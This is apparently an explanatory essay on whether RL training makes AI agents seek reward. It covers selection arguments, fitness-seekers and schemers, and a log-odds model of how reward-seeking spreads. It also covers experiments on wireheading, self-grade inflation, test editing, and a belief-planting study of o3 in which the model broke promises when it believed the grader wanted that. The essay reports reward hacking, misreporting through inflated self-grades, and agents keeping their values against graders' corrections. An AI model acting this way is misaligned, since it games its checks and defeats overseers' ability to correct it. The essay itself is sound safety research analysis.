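Human behavior may also lead us to expect too much of artificial agents. As the pessimist in *Self-dialogue* suggests, we are protected partly because our rewards depend in part on our thoughts, and partly because we can stay away from nicotine. The rewards of an agent with a behaviorist reward function don't depend on its thoughts, and the agent can't stay away from its graders' mistakes.

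### Whether the agent goes on learning

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent keeps learning after the discovery. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* considers an alternative, in which developers freeze the value function and let only the world model keep learning. If an agent exploits flaws in its reward function because its desires fit that function too closely, perhaps developers should stop updating those desires at some point, though Byrnes offers no elegant way to choose when.

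The examples already worked out show what is at stake.

| After the agent learns about its reward channel | Agent that keeps learning | Agent with frozen values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It gives itself a reward of 10 by accident | The value of doing it again rises from 0.5 to 5.25 | The value stays at 0.5, below an honest email at 0.8 |
| The graders start opening the accounts | One penalty lowers the value of a concealed violation from 1 to −0.5 | The value stays at 1 |
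| The graders keep making mistakes it can predict | Helpfulness gradually loses its weight to approval | Helpfulness keeps the weight it had |

Freezing protects the agent from addiction and drift, but it also preserves every bad lesson the agent has already learned. Byrnes notes that continual learning can't help with irreversible actions or with situations the agent deliberately avoids. Seizing the reward channel could be irreversible, or it could be something the agent avoids, so continual learning might not help much in the case where it is most needed.

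Freezing the agent's values also removes a possible reason to leave the reward channel alone, because tampering can no longer train the agent to care more about reward. If the agent gives reward even a little weight, and can enter its own scores without neglecting its emails or alarming the operators, it loses nothing by doing so. This holds even if the scores are no longer used for learning, provided the agent values the number in memory. So freezing is much safer if the agent gives reward no weight at all.

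An agent with access to its own code might do the freezing itself. The optimist in *Self-dialogue* suggests that it could lock in its present desires by switching off its TD learning, either at certain times or permanently. But it would have to understand its own training first, and by then it may have handled many emails. In the earlier example, approval overtook helpfulness after about 26 emails, so an agent that worked out how to freeze itself after 1,000 would lock in a desire for approval.

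## Whether training selects for reward-seeking, in theory and in experiments

An agent that freezes its own values keeps the values training has already given it. Many people expect these to include a desire for reward. They argue that training keeps changing an agent in ways that raise its reward, and that an agent that aims at reward should earn more of it than one that aims at something else. After enough training, only agents that aim at reward should therefore be left.

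### The comparison with evolution

Turner thinks this argument proves too much, because it would also imply that animals want to maximize their inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of their genes they and their relatives pass on. Evolution selected animals for fitness, but they want things like food, sex and safety, and people who understand genetics well still use contraception. So selecting agents for something doesn't guarantee that they will want it.

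He also points out that training selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training that selects for reward also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects.

Something like this happened years ago in CoinRun, a simple video game. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts how an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, so it picked up neither the designers' goal nor a desire for reward. But it did not know it was in training and had no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, so it is a poor guide to agents that do think about reward.

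The comparison with evolution has the same weakness. No animal before humans could think about its genetic fitness, and humans have known about genes for only a few generations. The email agent may know about graders from its first day, and training adjusts its values after every email. Evolution shows that selection can fail to produce a desire for what it selects for, but we can't infer from it how often that happens in a learner that already has a concept of that target.

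Turner's point about red objects is stronger, but it holds only while reward perfectly matches task performance. If graders make mistakes, an agent that foresees some of them can get more reward than one that just does the task, so training can select for foreseeing them.

### Fitness-seekers

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has tried to work out which motives this kind of selection would favor. Its behavioral selection model starts from the idea that a pattern of thought becomes more common during training if it goes along with high reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses the model to describe three families of motives that could all score about as well as possible:

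- Fitness-seekers want to score well, or want something closely tied to it, such as being the version of the AI that developers keep.
- Schemers want something they can get only later, and score well in order to be around to get it.
- Kludges are collections of narrower motives that add up to high-scoring behavior. An email agent might like correct bills, polite wording and quick replies, for instance.

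Fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges can all earn the same reward, so reward alone doesn't determine which one training produces. Redwood Research suggests that fitness-seekers and schemers may have an advantage over kludges because they have a single goal that covers every task, so every task can strengthen it. A schemer also has to keep checking whether scoring well is still the best route to its distant goal. If that check never changes what the schemer does in training, training may gradually remove it, leaving a fitness-seeker.

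These are reasons to take fitness-seekers seriously, not to expect them, and Redwood Research says it is far from certain that they will arise. The agent with a planner seems well suited to developing a kludge of motivations, because its value function can attach some value to many concepts at once. Broad training would work against this by strengthening the concepts that are useful across all tasks.

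Fitness-seekers also differ in what exactly they want. The best-known kind wants reward on the current episode, meaning the stretch of actions that share a reward. Another kind cares only about the return on its present action, which is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present action and the later terms are the discounted rewards that follow it. If the whole job earns one reward at the end and there is no discounting, the two behave alike. They can come apart when different actions earn different rewards. Redwood Research suggests that developers could produce the second kind on purpose with a method like MONA, and that it might be safer, since an agent can hardly take over the world in one action. A third kind wants to keep its influence over how the deployed AI behaves, and would give up reward for that.

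Redwood Research proposes an "honest test" for finding some of these agents. Developers put the AI in a sealed environment and truthfully offer it full control over its weights and its training. An agent that wants reward now should set its reward to the maximum, while one that wants influence should behave well, because developers might not deploy an AI that misbehaved.

Such a test would come close to showing what the email agent values, because it would separate the number in memory from both the bill and the grader's opinion. An agent that cared only about bills would have no use for the number. But the agent would have to believe the offer, even though developers have strong reasons to interrupt it and train against what it did. Training too hard against agents that fail could also leave agents that distrust the test, or agents that want influence, which are harder to detect.

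Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* notes that current models often take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected answers to tests directly into their code. It describes this misbehavior as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking. However, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the selection model leaves out how an AI's motives change when the AI reflects on them. This is a large gap, and it includes the case of an agent that protects its love of correct bills.

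### How a rare motive could spread

*Physics of RL*, the post on which Byrnes commented, turns the selection argument into a small mathematical model. It divides an agent's attempts at a task into two types. In reward-seeking attempts, the agent thinks about how its work will be scored and acts on that. In all other attempts, it doesn't. The agent's expected reward is

R = pS + (1 − p)L

Here p is the share of attempts that are reward-seeking, and S, the reward-seeking skill, is the average reward those attempts earn. L is the average reward of the other attempts. The post calls it the local skill because those attempts rely on habits that work on one task and may not carry over to others. The difference S − L is the skill gap.

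The model represents p by its log-odds z:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), or equivalently z = ln( p / (1 − p) )

It represents S and L in the same way, so that all three can approach 1 without passing it. The share then changes much as it would under replicator dynamics, the equations that evolutionary game theorists use to describe how a strategy spreads through a population. In their basic form, each step of training changes the log-odds by

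z ← z + a(S − L)

where a is the learnability of reward-seeking, or how fast training can change it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that some standard learning rules approach replicator dynamics as their steps become very small.

Suppose graders wrongly reject one honest email in ten, so an agent that just does its job earns 0.9 on average. When the agent thinks about the graders, it foresees half of these mistakes, rewrites the email to avoid them and earns 0.95. The skill gap is 0.05, and with a learnability of 2, the log-odds z grow by 0.1 a step. If 1% of attempts are reward-seeking at the start, z begins at ln(1/99), or about −4.6. After about 46 steps, z reaches 0 and half of all attempts are reward-seeking. After about 46 more, the share is 99%.

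So a small advantage can make a rare way of thinking dominant quite quickly, but this depends heavily on the learning rule. If training instead changes z by following the slope of R, the growth has an extra factor of p(1 − p), which is only about 0.01 when the share is 1%. This factor is small because the agent rarely thinks about the graders, so that way of thinking is rarely rewarded.

| Starting share of reward-seeking attempts | Steps to reach half, basic replicator rule | Steps to reach half, following the slope of R |
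| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 46 | About 1,080 |
| 0.1% | 69 | About 10,100 |
| 0.01% | 92 | About 100,200 |

The skill gap also shrinks during training, because the agent gets better at the task. If the gap halves every 20 steps, the log-odds under the basic rule rise by only about 2.9 in total, and reward-seeking levels off at about 15% of attempts.

More varied training can change this outcome because learning on one task can transfer to others. Suppose the agent trains on 11 tasks at once, and a tenth of the change in reward-seeking on each task transfers to every other task. The log-odds of reward-seeking on each task then grow twice as fast. If the local skills don't transfer, the gap closes no sooner than before, and reward-seeking ends up at about 76% instead of 15%.

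The main prediction of *Physics of RL* is that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In its simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more tasks it took to become dominant, and the relationship was roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. Reward-seeking can also become dominant when the agent starts out no better at it than at the task, if the agent improves at reward-seeking much faster.

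The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic. For example, it assumes that practice at the task doesn't help the agent at all when it is thinking about reward, but an agent that wants a good score for correcting a bill still has to know how to correct one. One commenter wanted the model to include how hard things are to learn. If reward-seeking only adds to the local skill, it may be easier for training to improve the local skill a bit more. The same commenter said that arithmetic also helps on many tasks and isn't reward-seeking. Doing what the customer asked isn't reward-seeking either, and it transfers just as well.

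*Physics of RL* proposes testing the model on small language models whose skill gap and starting share researchers can set, first on single tasks and then on many. There is already a hint that the gap can be positive. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic research in which suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader during training changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward.

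Hiding the reward channel should reduce the gap, because the agent then has to guess what graders want. If poor guesses lowered its reward-seeking skill to 0.88 in the example, the gap would fall to −0.02, and reward-seeking would become rarer.

An agent with a value function could also change much faster than the right-hand column of the table suggests. That column describes a way of thinking that gains strength only when the agent acts on it, whereas a concept in a value function can gain weight whenever the agent has it in mind, even if it has never influenced a choice. In the earlier example of graders' mistakes, approval started with no weight and overtook helpfulness after about 26 emails.

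The model also counts a wide range of thoughts as reward-seeking, such as asking what the grader wants, what would change the agent's weights, or what number is in a certain memory cell. It even includes asking what a good grader would approve of, and an agent that does this might behave very well. So a high share of reward-seeking wouldn't show that the agent wanted to seize its reward channel.

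### When two motives earn the same reward

If graders make no mistakes, caring about bills and caring about the score earn exactly the same reward, so the skill gap is zero. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a 2026 post by the research group Geodesic, shows that a common type of model-free training can still change the balance between the two motives, though Turner's reply might suggest otherwise. In this type of training, the change in a motive's strength is proportional to its advantage over the average and to how often the agent acts on it. If two motives are equally good, the more common one gains more each time.

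Suppose the email agent succeeds in 6% of its early attempts because it cares about the bill and in 3% because it cares about the score. The other 91% fail and get no reward. Once the agent's success rate reaches 99%, caring about the bill accounts for about 29 times as many successes as caring about the score. If the starting shares had been reversed, the ratio would be reversed too, and the agent's record would look the same.

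This supports Turner's advice to make the agent care about the task early. But the protection weakens once one motive leads to more reward than another. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest work succeeds on 80% of tasks and cheating always succeeds. If honest work is more common at the start, the agent learns to work honestly first, but switches to cheating with enough further training.

The lack of a value function in Geodesic's model also matters. In a weighted sum like the one used earlier, two concepts that are always active together get identical updates. If the bill starts with a weight of 0.06 and the score with 0.03, and the reward is always 1, they end at 0.515 and 0.485. The bill's larger starting weight, which was decisive in the model-free agent, hardly matters here, and the agent ends up valuing both about equally. Blocking would keep the score's weight small only if the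 agent had learned nearly all of the bill's weight first.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The best evidence that real training can produce reward-seeking comes from the July 2026 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI that found o3's honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues wanted to measure how far a model's behavior follows those beliefs. This is hard to do by watching the model at work, because a model that seeks reward and one that pursues what developers want will act the same way as long as the grader rewards what developers want.

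To put the two in conflict, the researchers first wrote a description of an imaginary world, such as one in which OpenAI's automatic grader prefers single quotation marks in code. A language model expanded this into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. The researchers then took the model they were testing and trained it on these documents as if they were ordinary text. The documents describe only what various parties want and never show an AI responding to it, because the model might then have simply copied that behavior.

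In early attempts, the researchers changed the model's beliefs about one party at a time, and this gave confusing results. A model that they had trained to please OpenAI's leaders also followed a made-up European law, because it reasoned that the leaders would surely want it to obey the law. So in the main experiments, as in the one about promises, the researchers set one party's preferences against another's. They compare the two copies of the model by

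gap = logit(A) − logit(B), where logit(x) = ln( x / (1 − x) )

A is how often the model does something when it believes the grader wants it and the other party wants the opposite. B is how often it does the same thing when it believes the reverse.

For the promises, the late checkpoint's 87% and 9% give a log-odds gap of about 4.2, so the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68. The early checkpoint's 40% and 24% give a gap of about 0.75, so the belief roughly doubled the odds. A scenario about falsifying regulatory reports also showed a small difference early in training and a large one late.

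Most of the study concerns choices with no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers made 36 copies of each of four o3 checkpoints, covering every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and European law, and tried them on 14 coding tests. Averaged over the tests, o3 increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, whichever party the grader was paired with. The gaps changed comparatively little in pairings without the grader, so the late checkpoint hadn't merely become more responsive to documents in general. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other two.

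To check the method, the researchers trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please a party of their choosing. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests it showed a version trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers also tested models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained them on coding problems. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents contained nothing about editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than that one way of cheating.

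These results call for caution, partly because the trend over training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have had side effects. After training on either set, the early checkpoint broke fewer promises than before, possibly because honesty comes up so often in all the documents. And if the method finds nothing in another model, that might only mean the model didn't absorb the documents.

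The study also can't show whether the model valued reward as an end or as a means, because a model that only wanted to avoid retraining would follow the grader too, as long as the grader had power over it. The model never had to choose between the grader's approval and the reward number itself, so its behavior could come from valuing either one.

Hiding the email agent's reward channel wouldn't remove its beliefs about graders, and such beliefs were enough to lead o3 to seek reward. But o3 has no built-in planner or separate value function, and it knew about graders from the start. A planner that learned about graders only after thousands of rewarded emails might behave differently.

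### Agents that can set their own reward

Other experiments give an agent direct access to its reward channel. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, put agents in a small grid world where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. As well as a reward for finishing, the agents had three "needs", which grew over time and which they could relieve by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each step also earned them

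reward = D(before) − D(after), where D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

Each h is the level of one need and starts at 0.5, so D starts at 0.75. In some runs, one of the agent's seven actions set all three needs to zero. Taking that action at the start earned 0.75. As the needs grew back, the agent lost as much reward as taking the action again could earn back, so it could never get more than 0.75 from its needs in an episode, however often it took the action.

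An agent that pressed once or twice and also finished the task would have earned at least 1.46 in every layout that Metoyer checked, so the agents had an incentive to do the task. But they learned to do it in only 2 of 80 runs with the reset action available, compared with 71 of 80 without it. On a second task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the reset action and 20 of 20 without it. With a penalty of 0.1 for each press, the agents learned to do the task in every run, while a penalty of 0.01 helped in very few runs.

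Metoyer calls this wireheading, and it shows that an easy way of tampering can ruin training even when the most rewarding plan includes the task. It is weak evidence that training selects for agents that want reward, because these agents earned much less than they could have and their choices stayed nearly random. An agent that picked among seven actions at random would press the reset about 91 times in an episode of 640 steps, so frequent presses alone don't show that an agent wanted to press it. The result fits Turner's advice about keeping the button away from an agent early in training better than the selection argument.

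Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, used a process closer to evolution than designing innate drives by hand. He had a computer search through 240 combinations of drives for those that best helped agents learn two tasks. The combination he selected also helped on a task outside the search. But when he added a free reset action to one of the original tasks, average success over the course of training fell from 83% to 14%, which was worse than with no innate drives. Selection had produced useful drives without making them robust to a shortcut that was absent during the search, much as evolution gave people drives that are usually useful but vulnerable to newer shortcuts such as heroin.

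Both of Metoyer's experiments used model-free agents that could observe the state of their needs. The reset was one of their ordinary actions from the first step, so they could constantly try it by chance. An email agent with a hidden reward channel has no such ready-made action, and a planner might work out that repeating the reset is pointless.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) had two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answer a question and then grade their own answer between 0 and 1. In one condition, that grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an outside measure of accuracy.

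If honest work can earn a model at most some amount r below 1, and giving itself a false grade always earns 1, then false grading earns at least 1 − r more at every step, whatever weight the model gives to later rewards. As this predicts, Llama's reward on a summarizing task rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Its grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. Much of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, but tying reward to the grades added considerably to it. Inflated grades didn't always come with low accuracy, since Mistral reached an accuracy of about 0.75 in arithmetic while still inflating its grades.

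A model doesn't need a concept of reward to behave like this. It received a high reward after writing a high grade, so training made high grades more common, as it would any other rewarded output. In Byrnes's table, this is tampering without planning. Taking the grade away from the model removed the incentive, and a hidden channel that the agent can't reach would also remove it. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades anyway, for example to influence whether developers deploy it.

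### A learning rule that protects present values

None of these experiments trained an agent with a built-in planner, hid its reward, and later offered it the task, the grader's approval and the reward number separately. There is more direct evidence on whether an agent can keep its values when it finds a way to tamper with its reward. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested a learning rule that builds goal preservation into the training code. The rule is a practical version of Everitt and Hutter's idea of judging every future by the current reward function.

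Under the rule, the agent treats each new experience as a proposed change to itself. It forecasts how training would continue with and without the experience, scores both forecasts with a frozen copy of its reward predictor and value function, and learns from the experience only if doing so wouldn't lower the score. In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks where the reward could be exploited, the rule reduced exploitation while the agents kept improving at the intended task.

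We can apply the new rule to the earlier email agent, which valued writing an honest email at 0.8 and entering a reward of 10 at 0.5. After it enters a reward by accident, the agent uses its present values to compare two futures over, say, its next 100 jobs. If it learns from the accident, it will enter rewards instead of writing emails, for a total value of 50. If it doesn't, it will write honest emails, for a total of 80. It therefore discards the experience, and the value it gives to entering a reward stays at 0.5 instead of rising to 5.25.

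The rule could work with a hidden reward channel, because the training code can make the comparison without the agent seeing its reward. But its success doesn't show that an agent would develop a similar protection by itself, since Opryshko and colleagues wrote this one into the learning rule.

The rule would also protect bad values. The agent described earlier had learned to value a concealed violation at 1 and honest work at 0. It receives its first penalty when the graders start opening the accounts. The agent expects that learning from the penalty would lead it to do only honest work, which it still values at 0, while ignoring the penalty would let it keep collecting 1 for each violation. The rule would therefore discard the penalty, and the graders' attempt to correct the agent would fail.
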